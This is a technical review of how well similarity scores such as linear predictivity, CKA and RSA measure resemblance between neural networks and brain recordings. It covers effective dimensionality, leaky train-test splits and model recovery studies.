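For V1, by contrast, the eigenvalues mattered more than the alignment. Canatar and colleagues combined eigenvalues from the first or last stage of each network with alignment from either stage. The early eigenvalues gave lower error, and the choice of alignment made little difference. Most of the advantage of early layers therefore came from their eigenvalues, which are computed without neural data.

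The theory also shows how networks can reach the same error in different ways. Write $\widetilde W_i = W_iE_i$ for the error from pattern $i$. Then

$$E_g = R\sqrt{D}, \qquad R = \sqrt{\sum_i \widetilde W_i^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \widetilde W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \widetilde W_i^2}$$

$D$ is roughly the number of patterns over which the error is spread. A standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one predicted V2, V4 and IT about equally well, but the adversarially trained network's error was spread over fewer patterns. Canatar and colleagues had expected to find more variety of this kind.

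### Does dimensionality drive the score?

In the worked example, the even network did well because it had two strong patterns instead of one. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, argue that something similar explains much of the success of real networks. They measure effective dimensionality as

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

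This is a soft count of the directions that carry substantial variance. It is 1.02 for the steep network above and 2 for the even one.

One argument that dimensionality affects the score starts from a simulation in which a brain and a network each represent some of the many ways in which natural images vary. Regression can reweight the network's directions freely, so a higher-dimensional network, which covers more directions, is more likely to include those the brain uses. Dimensionality will largely determine the scores if networks differ greatly in dimensionality and all overlap at least somewhat with the brain. If they differ mainly in *which* directions they represent, the scores will depend largely on how well those directions align with the brain's. Alignment may also be best at an intermediate dimensionality.

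To find out which case applies, they examined 568 layers, mostly from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks that were untrained or trained in different ways. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted macaque IT substantially better. This held separately among untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks. It also held when they compared the same layer across networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can explain it. A similar relationship appeared in human fMRI data from an area involved in object recognition, but it was weaker in most earlier visual areas and absent in monkey V1.

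Elmoznino and Bonner acknowledge that their theory predicts higher scores for high-dimensional networks even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. On this account, a network can raise its score by representing a wider range of features, without resembling the brain more closely. This is a problem for using the score as a measure of similarity.

Two findings suggest that the effect is not just an artefact of regression. First, the relationship also appeared with RSA, which fits no weights. Second, Elmoznino and Bonner tested how well networks could learn 50 object categories they had not seen in training. They averaged the activations for 50 images of each category and assigned new images to the nearest average. Networks with higher effective dimensionality did much better, so their extra directions carried useful information.

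Canatar and colleagues tested the claim on their own networks and found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any area. Part of the disagreement comes from how each team measured dimensionality. Canatar and colleagues kept the activations at every position in the image, while Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each convolutional filter's activations over all positions. Elmoznino and Bonner wanted to measure how many kinds of feature a network represents, not how those features vary across space.

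When Canatar and colleagues also averaged activations over positions and tuned the ridge penalty to suit, they found the relationship in IT. But the averaged activations generally predicted neurons worse, so averaging had discarded information that the regression could use. Elmoznino and Bonner report that the relationship still holds in their networks without averaging, but is weaker.

The choice of networks matters too. Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing effective dimensionality between very different architectures, since normalization steps can stretch or shrink directions for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. They use this to explain why Conwell and colleagues, who compared a much more varied set of networks, also found no correlation among trained ones. The defence is reasonable, but it limits the claim to networks of similar design.

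The number of images also limits the measured effective dimensionality, which can't exceed $P-1$ with $P$ images. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) defines the quantity of interest as the value for unlimited images and neurons, but any experiment uses a limited sample. Canatar and colleagues calculated effective dimensionality from the images in each neural experiment, only 135 for V1 and V2, while Elmoznino and Bonner used 10,000 photographs.

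Effective dimensionality is different from the number of units. Kubilius and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of features in a layer and its IT score. For V4, having more than 1,000 features helped a little ($r = 0.46$).

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each network to the fewer than ten dimensions it shared most widely with other networks, and its representational similarity to human visual cortex barely changed. Yet *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, also from Bonner's laboratory, reports that the cortex spreads information about images over thousands of dimensions that are shared across people. The two findings are compatible if the similarity measure mostly reflects the few dimensions with the largest variance, as RSA and CKA tend to do. A network could then lose most of its lower-variance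 dimensions with little effect on its similarity.

Higher dimensionality does seem to raise scores among similar convolutional networks, but it doesn't explain high scores in general. The eigenvalue swaps are the most direct test so far, because they change the spectrum while holding alignment fixed, and for IT, the results favour alignment as the explanation. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after dimensionality reduction, which also counts against a purely dimensional explanation.

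### How much data the regression gets

The worked example suggests that more training images should raise scores considerably, especially for networks whose useful patterns are weak. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) confirmed this in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* by evaluating more than 600 networks on eight datasets, the largest with 70,000 images. The datasets contained electrode, fMRI, EEG and MEG recordings. (EEG and MEG pick up electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head.)

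Gokce and colleagues scaled up the number of images used to fit the map, the networks' ordinary training, and additional training on neural data. The number of images had the largest effect on the score, with each tenfold increase adding about the same amount. The additional training on neural data typically changed scores by no more than 0.01 to 0.02.

They also fitted curves to estimate where the scores would level off with unlimited images. The estimate was above 0.9 for a large set of macaque recordings, about 0.8 for one fMRI dataset, and a perfect 1.0 for four others. The 1.0 is hard to take literally, because scores on those four datasets were between 0.25 and 0.46 with all the data, and the curves extrapolate far beyond the measured scores.

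More data can also change which network or layer predicts best. In the table, the steep network with all the neural variance on its first pattern has the lower error at both sample sizes. If 1% of the variance moved to the weak pattern, its error would still be lower with 100 images (0.017 against 0.028) but higher with 1,000 (0.003 against 0.0004). Canatar and colleagues saw such a reversal with real data. Among the layers they plotted, one late layer of a ResNet-18 had the lowest error for IT with few training images and the highest with many.

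Recording more neurons makes the median score for an area more stable but doesn't improve the prediction of any one neuron, because each neuron has its own regression. Measures such as CKA compare whole populations, so a small sample of neurons can distort the geometry being compared. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) develops a theory of this problem and sketches how it might extend to regression, but doesn't test that extension.

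A more flexible readout can also raise the score without any change to the network. Gokce and colleagues replaced the linear map with one that uses attention to select information from different parts of the image before a final linear step. When they shared the attention step among subjects, the score on the large macaque dataset rose from 0.801 to 0.846. The average over six datasets rose only from 0.516 to 0.527, and the linear map remained better for two of them. The macaque result shows that some of the apparent gap between a network and a brain comes from the map.

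### Images, layers and penalties

The network's eigenvalues describe how it responds to a particular set of images, so they can change greatly when the images change. Canatar and colleagues show this for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The eigenvalues of its early layers fell off more slowly than those of its late layers with the texture images used for V1 and V2, but faster with the images used for V4 and IT, which show objects placed on natural backgrounds.

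Researchers often cite the finding that early layers best predict V1 and late layers best predict IT as evidence of a shared hierarchy. In the V1 data, early layers did better mainly because of their eigenvalues, which depend on the choice of images. Part of the match may come from testing V1 with textures and IT with objects. The match between late layers and IT is less open to this objection because it resulted from alignment.

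The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of network. Canatar and colleagues found clearer trends in their error measures across the stages within networks than between supervised architectures. A ranking of networks therefore depends heavily on how researchers pick the layers. Gokce and colleagues chose one layer per brain area for each dataset by cross-validation, using only the training images.

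The ridge penalty also matters because it suppresses weakly expressed patterns. In the worked example, the steep network had an error of 0.75 when 90% of the neural variance followed its weak pattern. Reducing the penalty from 0.99 to 0.0099 lowers that error to about 0.008, although the alignment is unchanged. Real recordings are noisy, so a regression with a penalty that low would often fit the noise along with the signal. When Canatar and colleagues used their tiny penalty on activations averaged over positions, several layers had unusually high errors.

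Using the same penalty for every network can favour networks with some spectra over others. Tuning the penalty separately for each network, as Gokce and colleagues do, compares more fairly how well each one can predict. But it also removes some of the strictness that a penalty adds to the regression, because a network that expresses the relevant information only weakly can be given a smaller penalty.

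### Test sets that leak

Testing on held-out data works only if the regression can't get the answers from the training data in some other way. This can go badly wrong in studies of language, where researchers record people's brain activity while they read or hear text. The researchers then give the same text to a language model, a network trained to predict words, and fit a regression from its activations to the recordings.

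In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-examined an influential comparison of 43 language models by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021). The best model, GPT2-XL, had accounted for all of the explainable variance in one dataset. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, works by predicting upcoming words.

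In that dataset, people in an fMRI scanner read passages of three or four sentences. The original analysis assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore predict some of the test signal from a model that merely gives neighbouring sentences similar activations.

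To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about language. Each sentence gets its own feature, blurred so that it overlaps with the features of nearby sentences in the same passage. Because different passages share no features, the baseline necessarily scores zero when whole passages are held out for testing.

With random splits, the baseline matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets in the original comparison. In an earlier analysis of the fMRI passages, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

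The leak also changed the conclusions. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted the fMRI responses to passages best with random splits, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, Feghhi and colleagues found correlations of −0.929 and −0.764 between the scores from the two kinds of split, so a researcher using random splits would have tended to choose the layers that predicted responses to held-out passages worst. Holding out whole passages also removed the consistent advantage of models that read only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, over models that use the words on both sides.

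Some findings survived. GPT2-XL still scored above zero at predicting brain responses with whole passages held out, and models that take context into account still beat those that give a word the same representation everywhere. But proper splits don't remove every confound. Feghhi and colleagues found that an untrained GPT2-XL added nothing to what a sentence's length and its position in the passage already explained. The 2021 study had treated the high scores of untrained models as a sign that their architecture was brain-like.

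In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Nastase agrees with the criticism of random splits but warns against extending it to the whole field. Most of the language studies he checked held out continuous stretches of text or entire stories. He also points out that the reanalysed datasets are small and unusual, and that larger studies have independently found that models which predict words better also predict brain activity better. However, the leak also affects more typical datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, shows that random splits inflate scores on two collections of fMRI recordings from people listening to stories.

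The macaque image benchmarks are less vulnerable to leaks through time, because each response averages about 50 presentations from different points in the experiment. But their training and test sets contain the same 64 objects, so a high score shows that a regression generalises to new views and backgrounds, but is weaker evidence that it generalises to new objects.

Even without leaks, the choice of measure can determine whether a study gets a positive result. In *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023) surveyed more than 30 studies and judged the overall evidence ambiguous. They describe one reanalysis of decoding (regression from brain activity to language features) in which only one of several measures gave positive results. On that measure, a prediction only has to be closer to the correct item than to an incorrect one.

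### High scores without the task variables

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random numbers instead of a network's activations and adjusted the numbers step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys. Along the way, they trained linear classifiers on this synthetic data to see whether it contained the information the animals needed for their tasks.

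In one experiment, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Classifiers could tell from the neural recordings which of the two the monkey was supposed to judge. Synthetic data could score close to the maximum of 1 on CKA, or on linear regression without a penalty or held-out data, even though classifiers did worse on it than on the recordings. Even with cross-validated ridge regression, some settings let synthetic data score highly without representing the task variables as the neural data did.

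CKA and regression scores give most weight to whatever varies most. Cloos and colleagues illustrated this with target data that had one strong component and one weak one. As they optimised synthetic data for either score, it captured the strong component early and the weak one only when the score was already high. When they optimised a Procrustes score instead, the synthetic data captured the weak component much sooner. If a task variable accounts for 2% of the variance in the recordings, synthetic data that captures everything else gets an $R^2$ of 0.98.

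The threshold for a good score differed between datasets. Synthetic data carried most of the task information at Procrustes scores above 0.5 in one dataset, but only above 0.8 in another. A score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the important variables are distributed in the recordings.

We cannot tell from the score alone whether a network lacks a variable the animal needs. Such extreme failures are less likely in practice, because nobody proposes random numbers as a model of the brain. Real networks have to compute their activations from an image, and a network trained to recognise objects must represent object categories somewhere. But this reasoning depends on knowing how the network was trained.

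## Whether the score can tell different systems apart

Two networks with the same linear predictivity score can behave differently, and the score can't show which one behaves more like a person. Small differences in score are little help if measurement errors are nearly as large. Suppose the measured IT scores of a group of networks have a standard deviation of 0.016, and errors that vary between networks have a standard deviation of 0.010. Real differences then account for 61% of the variance in the scores, so even a perfect linear relation between true scores and behaviour would produce a measured correlation of about 0.78.

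The 0.010 is invented, but 0.016 is the spread that Han and colleagues found when they ran 15 networks, including AlexNet, several ResNets and four vision transformers, through Brain-Score. The spread was 0.021 for V2 and 0.023 for V4. The exception was V1, where three networks with a first stage designed to mimic known properties of V1 scored clearly higher than the rest.

### Different networks, similar scores

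Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, examined how much of this similarity comes from fitting. They compared nine convolutional architectures, with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters, against fMRI responses in the IT of 24 people viewing 62 images. They used RSA with weights fitted to reproduce the distances between IT responses, first for the principal components of each layer and then for the layers. They tested the fitted weights on images and people not used in the fitting.

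Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124%. After training and fitting, all nine architectures did equally well.

Reweighting can remove real differences between networks. Storrs and colleagues describe two networks that both have edge detectors for every angle, but one has most of its units tuned to a single angle. Without fitting, the two networks predict quite different distances between images. Fitting can reduce the weight on the surplus units, which removes the difference. This is a problem for testing whether a network's training produces a brain-like mixture of features, but it may not matter for finding out which features a brain area contains.

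Storrs and colleagues conclude that the deep hierarchy of local nonlinear filters shared by the architectures matters more for modelling IT than their differences do. Conwell and colleagues (2024) also found that very different architectures scored similarly in a large survey. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variety of a network's training images had the most consistent influence on the scores in that survey.

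### Another brain as the target

Neuroscientists usually compare a network's score with the noise ceiling. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose comparing it with the similarity between two brains instead. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. To pass the NeuroAI version, a model's internal responses must also differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differ from another's.

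Choose any measure $\mathcal{M}$ of the distance between two sets of responses. With $X_i$ and $X_j$ as the responses of two animals and $X_m$ as the model's, compute two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of the whole organism must also pass when tested on behaviour. Researchers can test a model of a single area on that area's responses alone.

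Some familiar benchmarks leave networks little room to improve. Feather and colleagues report that networks predict the macaque IT recordings behind Brain-Score about 90% as well as one animal's recordings predict another's, and that the figure for mouse visual cortex is nearly as high. They recommend moving to new datasets instead of competing for small gains on the old ones. The gap is still wide in other brain areas, such as the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex.

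Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few animals, because a statistical test on a small sample often misses a real difference. Brain-Score's IT recordings come from two monkeys, which allows only two comparisons between brains, one in each direction. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too lenient, but blame the datasets and suggest measuring how the similarity between animals changes with more neurons, images or repeats. Even with perfect data, several quite different networks could pass.

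### Forty-seven networks and ten people watching videos

Höfling's team applied the brain-to-brain comparison to 47 networks. The brain data came from 10 people who watched about 1,100 three-second videos in an fMRI scanner. For each network and each of 19 visual regions, the team chose the best layer using 1,000 training videos, then computed linear predictivity (with ridge regression) and RSA on 102 other videos.

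Networks from the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, scored highest overall on both measures. Versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, scored nearly as high. These networks differ in architecture, training data and task.

Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten people to get a 95% confidence interval for the top network's average score. They counted any network whose average fell inside this interval as equivalent to the best. In most regions, several networks qualified. The rule is only a heuristic, because it ignores uncertainty in the other network's score and doesn't use the fact that both networks were scored on the same ten people. A paired comparison might separate some of the ties.

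The scores separated weak networks from strong ones. More than half of the 47 networks were versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on indoor scenes, each for a different task such as estimating depth. These consistently scored lower than the rest. It is harder to choose among the networks near the top, which modellers most want to compare.

Those networks already scored close to the ceiling on linear predictivity. In most regions, the best network predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. RSA scores did not saturate in this way.

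| Measure | Network | Region | Score relative to another person's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | CLIP with a ResNet-50 | LO1 (object-selective cortex) | 1.33 |
| Linear predictivity | V-JEPA 2, large | V1 | 1.10 |
| Linear predictivity | V-JEPA 2, giant | MT (motion area) | 0.88 |
| RSA | V-JEPA 2, giant, higher resolution | Best of the 19 regions | 0.86 |
| RSA | V-JEPA 2, giant, higher resolution | Worst of the 19 regions | 0.30 |

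A network can score above 1 without being more like a person's brain than another person's brain is, because one person's fMRI responses are a noisy predictor of another's, while a network's activations contain no measurement noise. The V1 score of 1.10 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.17. When Höfling and colleagues removed much of the noise by averaging the other nine people's responses before making the prediction, the target was substantially higher, and they think it may be a more meaningful one for models. So the saturation depends partly on the choice of reference.

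### Relations between regions

To separate the tied networks, Höfling and colleagues added a second test. They took one person's responses in a region, such as V1, and measured how well they matched another person's responses in each of the 19 regions. These 19 scores are the region's *alignment pattern*. The patterns were consistent across people. With RSA as the measure, one person's pattern correlated with the average pattern of other people at 0.68 to 0.91, depending on the region.

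They then computed the same scores for the network layer that best matched V1 and correlated them with the human pattern. A good model of V1 should match V1 well and later areas less well, because later areas respond to more complex features. A layer that predicts all of them equally well may provide useful features for a regression, but it is a doubtful model of V1. Under linear predictivity, the V-JEPA networks scored similarly on V1 and higher areas.

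No network reproduced the human patterns as well as another person's brain did. Höfling and colleagues then kept only the networks equivalent to the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern. This left far fewer candidates in most regions and ruled out the V-JEPA networks in most of them, despite their high ordinary scores.

The main evidence for the second test is that the patterns are consistent across people. Höfling and colleagues also compared the patterns with a map of the nerve fibres connecting the regions, based on scans of 1,065 people. The two were more similar than chance in only six of the 19 regions, and the anatomical support was strongest in early visual cortex. The test can use any measure, but the main results use RSA because linear predictivity was nearly saturated.

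### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Surveys of real brains don't show whether very different networks are about equally good models of IT or the score is too insensitive to identify the better one. Han and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the brain with a network, so they knew the correct answer.

Han and colleagues used six architectures: three convolutional networks, a recurrent one (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each served in turn as the target, standing in for the brain. The candidates always included a network with the same architecture as the target, usually trained from different starting weights. They used 3,200 images of the kind in Brain-Score's IT benchmark and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. The responses had no noise, so the task was much easier than identifying a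 model from real recordings.

Regression gave the correct architecture the highest median score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, when ResNet18 stood in for the brain, CORnet-S sometimes predicted it better than another ResNet18 did. A researcher relying on the score would have concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, although some other architectures scored nearly as high.

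A more realistic test leaves out the correct architecture, since no candidate model matches a real brain in every detail. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers to see whether either measure could at least identify the right family. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target network | Linear regression | CKA |
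|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1 | 7 |

CKA therefore lost its advantage on the question neuroscientists are more likely to ask. Scores varied so much within each family that the answer could depend on which few networks a researcher included.

The images also made a difference. Han and colleagues measured how far the correct architecture stood out with the index

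$$\frac{s - \bar{s}}{s + \bar{s}}$$

where $s$ is its score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the others. Pictures of textures and noise, like those in Brain-Score's V1 and V2 benchmarks, gave the lowest values, even for early layers. Photographs from the web worked about as well as ImageNet images. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, against 3,000 or more of each other kind, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data.

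One comparison suggests that current networks are near the limit of what the method can identify. AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. So even if the brain were an AlexNet, the correct model might not score much higher than AlexNet already does. The comparison is rough because the brain score includes a correction for noise and each recording site pools several neurons.

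### Recovering a model from simulated choices

Han and colleagues left out noise, which is unavoidable in real experiments. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, included it, using behaviour in place of neural responses. Their data came from a task in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out.

To predict these choices from a network, they multiplied its final-layer activations $X$ by a fitted matrix $W$ and computed the similarity of every pair of images:

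$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top$$

The probability that image $a$ is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The constant $T$ sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted it until the simulated choices were as variable as people's. In the human data, the majority vote of 29 people predicted the thirtieth person's choice only 67.8% of the time.

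Researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices and used each fitted network to generate a set of artificial choices. They then fitted new weights for all 20 networks to each artificial set, including the network that had generated it. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the network that generated the choices should predict new ones best.

With a few thousand choices to fit, the correct network ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. This rate was still below 50% with 100,000 choices, and it levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million. Giving every network the same number of features did not help. When Avitan and Golan added ten more candidate networks, the rate levelled off near 70%.

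The mistakes were systematic. A version of CLIP repeatedly scored highest on data that other networks had generated. Networks tended to be harder to recover the more their geometry had changed when Avitan and Golan fitted them to human choices. Fitting moved all the networks towards the same human-like geometry, so those that moved furthest lost more of what distinguished them. Networks with high effective dimensionality after fitting were also harder to recover.

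A more restricted map made the right network easier to identify but predicted human choices less accurately, so choosing a method by accuracy alone would favour the one that was worst at telling networks apart. Avitan and Golan tried no fitting, one weight per unit, a map to ten dimensions, and the full matrix, and the predictions improved at each step. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the human noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

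These percentages do not apply to linear predictivity in the brain. A choice among three pictures contains much less information than the responses of hundreds of neurons, and Avitan and Golan say that it is unknown how severe the problem is for neural data. Their test was easy in one respect, because the correct model was always among the candidates.

### Equal scores from different parts of the response

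Some networks may tie because the score combines successes and failures in different parts of the brain's response into a single number. Suppose a region's responses vary equally along two dimensions. One network predicts the first dimension perfectly and the second not at all, while another does the reverse. Both explain 50% of the variance, though in different dimensions.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to detect such cases, which they call a recovery profile. They used fMRI responses from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times, and studied areas from V1 to V4. The method has three steps:

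1. Split the repeated responses to each image into two halves and predict one half from the other. Over many such splits, find the dimensions $u_j$ of the brain's response that the predictions recover most consistently, and give each a weight for how consistent it is.
2. Predict the same person's responses from a network, or from another person's brain. Find the directions along which these predictions vary, and make them the columns of a matrix $Q$.
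3. Compute how far each dimension lies within those directions:

$$c_j = \lVert Q^\top u_j \rVert^2$$

The result is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along that dimension and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. A recovery profile is the weighted average of $c_j$ over the first dimension, the first two, and so on up to the first ten. For predictions from another person's brain, the profile fell only from 0.959 to 0.868.

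Nakamura and colleagues then found 29 cases in which trained and untrained versions of the same architecture were nearly tied on the ordinary score, predicting a region with correlations no more than 0.01 apart. In 23 of these, the two networks' profiles differed by more than those of 90% of the pairs of human brains that were equally close in accuracy. In 21 cases, the trained network recovered more of the reproducible dimensions.

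The profile measures which dimensions the predictions vary along. Predictions can vary along a dimension and still be wrong about individual images, so the profile should accompany the ordinary score. Trained and untrained networks still differed in how many dimensions they covered when Nakamura and colleagues gave every regression the same small number of dimensions to use. The difference therefore did not arise only because cross-validation allowed some regressions to use more. The researchers did not test IT, the area most relevant to recognising objects.

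### Combining several measures

If each measure misses some differences, a combination might miss fewer. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested this on 35 vision networks, all trained on ImageNet. They grouped the networks into families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. A useful measure, they reasoned, should give higher similarity to two networks from the same family than to two from different families. They scored each measure with a form of $d'$:

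$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarities within and between families.

| Measure | Average $d'$ between families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
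| Two versions of CCA | 1.55 and 1.02 |
| Combined measure | 12.42 |

Linear predictivity did worse than the stricter measures, but its separation of 2.09 is still large. If the similarities were normally distributed, a pair from the same family would score higher than a pair from different families about 93% of the time. Comparisons between networks therefore make it much easier to tell systems apart than Brain-Score's IT scores do. Wu and colleagues fitted their regressions without the penalty that most brain benchmarks use, so the exact figure may not apply to ridge regression.

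The pattern was similar for fMRI data from four people, where the task was to match each visual area across people and separate it from other areas. These results conflict with the work on inter-animal transforms, in which ridge regression separated areas better than soft matching did. That study scored separation without dividing by the spread of the similarities, so the ranking of measures depends partly on the scoring method.

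To combine the measures, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a network in which similar systems have strong links. They then repeatedly updated each network using the average of the others. Links that appear in several measures grow stronger, and weak links that appear in only one tend to fade. Simply averaging the similarities worked much worse.

Part of the increase to 12.42 probably comes from the updating itself, which makes neighbouring systems more alike and so reduces the spread in the denominator of $d'$, even if it adds no new information. However, the clusters reflected more than architecture, since networks trained without labels grouped together whether they were convolutional or transformers.

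This test checked whether a measure could separate families of networks, which were labelled by how engineers had built and trained them. Two families could differ in architecture and still make the same decisions, and a measure that separated them would then be a worse guide to behaviour than one that did not. Wu and colleagues leave open whether linear predictivity separates families poorly because it is too flexible or because the families share the information that weighted sums can extract.

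## Whether the score follows behaviour when networks are compared with each other

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested several similarity measures directly against behaviour. Linear predictivity followed behaviour much less closely than measures that compare representational geometry.

The paper compares networks only with other networks. It recommends the results as guidance for comparing networks with brains, but that is an extrapolation.

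### Nineteen models and twenty image sets

The 19 models include transformers and convolutional networks such as AlexNet, VGG16 and several ResNets. Most were trained on ImageNet, but AlexNet, a ResNet and two transformers also appear untrained, with random weights. Comparing every model with every other gives 171 pairs.

The paper sometimes counts two layers of the same network as separate models. Most activations come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the network's classifier, but the paper also uses a second late layer from each transformer. It lists 13 layer sizes for ten networks. The total of 19 models fits if the untrained transformers also contribute two layers each, which would make 13 trained models and six untrained ones.

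Seventeen of the 20 datasets use the same 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, cars and knives, but change how the images look. Some show silhouettes or sketches, some add noise, and one combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other three have new categories: textures, flower species, and the faces of particular people.

For each dataset, Bo and colleagues made a table of how similar each pair of models is on a given measure. For linear predictivity, they fitted ridge regressions in both directions, correlated the predictions with the activations on held-out images, and averaged the two results. They also trained a new linear readout on each model's activations and made a second table of how similar the readouts' decisions were. They then correlated the two tables across pairs, so a high correlation means pairs with similar activations tend to make similar decisions.

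The paper's methods section defines eight measures of representation and nine of behaviour. Its discussion gives the same counts, but its overview figure gives nine and ten. The eight representational measures are linear predictivity, CCA, CKA, RSA, Procrustes, soft matching, a looser matching in which several units may share a partner, and a measure of how many nearest neighbours each image keeps from one network to the other. Of the nine behavioural measures, one compares the readouts' class probabilities, three compare how mistakes fall across categories, and five, including Cohen's kappa, compare which images each readout gets right.

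### Which measures followed behaviour

| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Linear predictivity therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how similarly pairs of models behave, and Procrustes for about half.

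Bo and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates trained networks from untrained ones. They used the same $d'$ that Wu and colleagues applied to families of networks, which is the difference between two average similarities divided by their typical spread. Here the first average is over pairs of trained networks, and the second is over pairs of one trained and one untrained network. A $d'$ of 0 means that trained networks are, on average, as similar to untrained networks as they are to each other.

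Averaged over datasets, $d'$ was 3.73 for Procrustes, 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. If the similarities were normally distributed, a trained pair would score as more alike than a mixed pair more than 99% of the time with Procrustes and about 65% of the time with linear predictivity, while chance would give 50%.

Behaviour clearly separates trained from untrained networks, with a $d'$ of at least 1.68 on every behavioural measure. But it hardly separates convolutional networks from transformers, with a $d'$ of at most 0.61, whereas soft matching separates them with a $d'$ of 1.61. Soft matching therefore detects differences in architecture that have little effect on behaviour. Wu and colleagues' ranking rewarded measures for separating networks by architecture and training method. They recommend interpreting each measure by the kind of structure it recovers, and Bo and colleagues'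 results suggest that separating architectures is the wrong criterion for someone interested in behaviour.

The behavioural measures also agreed with each other more than the representational ones did, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.58. Bo and colleagues take this as evidence that behaviour is a reliable standard, but some of the agreement follows from how the measures are defined. Five of the nine behavioural measures are computed from the same lists of right and wrong answers. Two of these five, the Hamming distance and the "agreement score", are the same quantity on different scales. The Hamming distance counts the images that one readout gets right and the other wrong, and if $h$ is the share of such images, the agreement score is $1-2h$. Kappa and the ordinary correlation between the lists are also identical when the two readouts are equally accurate.

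The figure of 0.58 also changed more between versions of the paper than the result for linear predictivity did. In an earlier version, which used only the 17 datasets with everyday categories, Bo and colleagues reported agreement of 0.75 among representational measures. Linear predictivity's correlation with behaviour was 0.26 in that version and 0.30 in the later one.

### How far the untrained networks drive the ranking

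If six of the 19 models are untrained, 78 of the 171 pairs consist of two trained models, 78 of a trained and an untrained model, and 15 of two untrained models. A measure could therefore do well just by giving low similarity to the mixed pairs, which are nearly half of the total, even if it could not show which trained networks behave alike.

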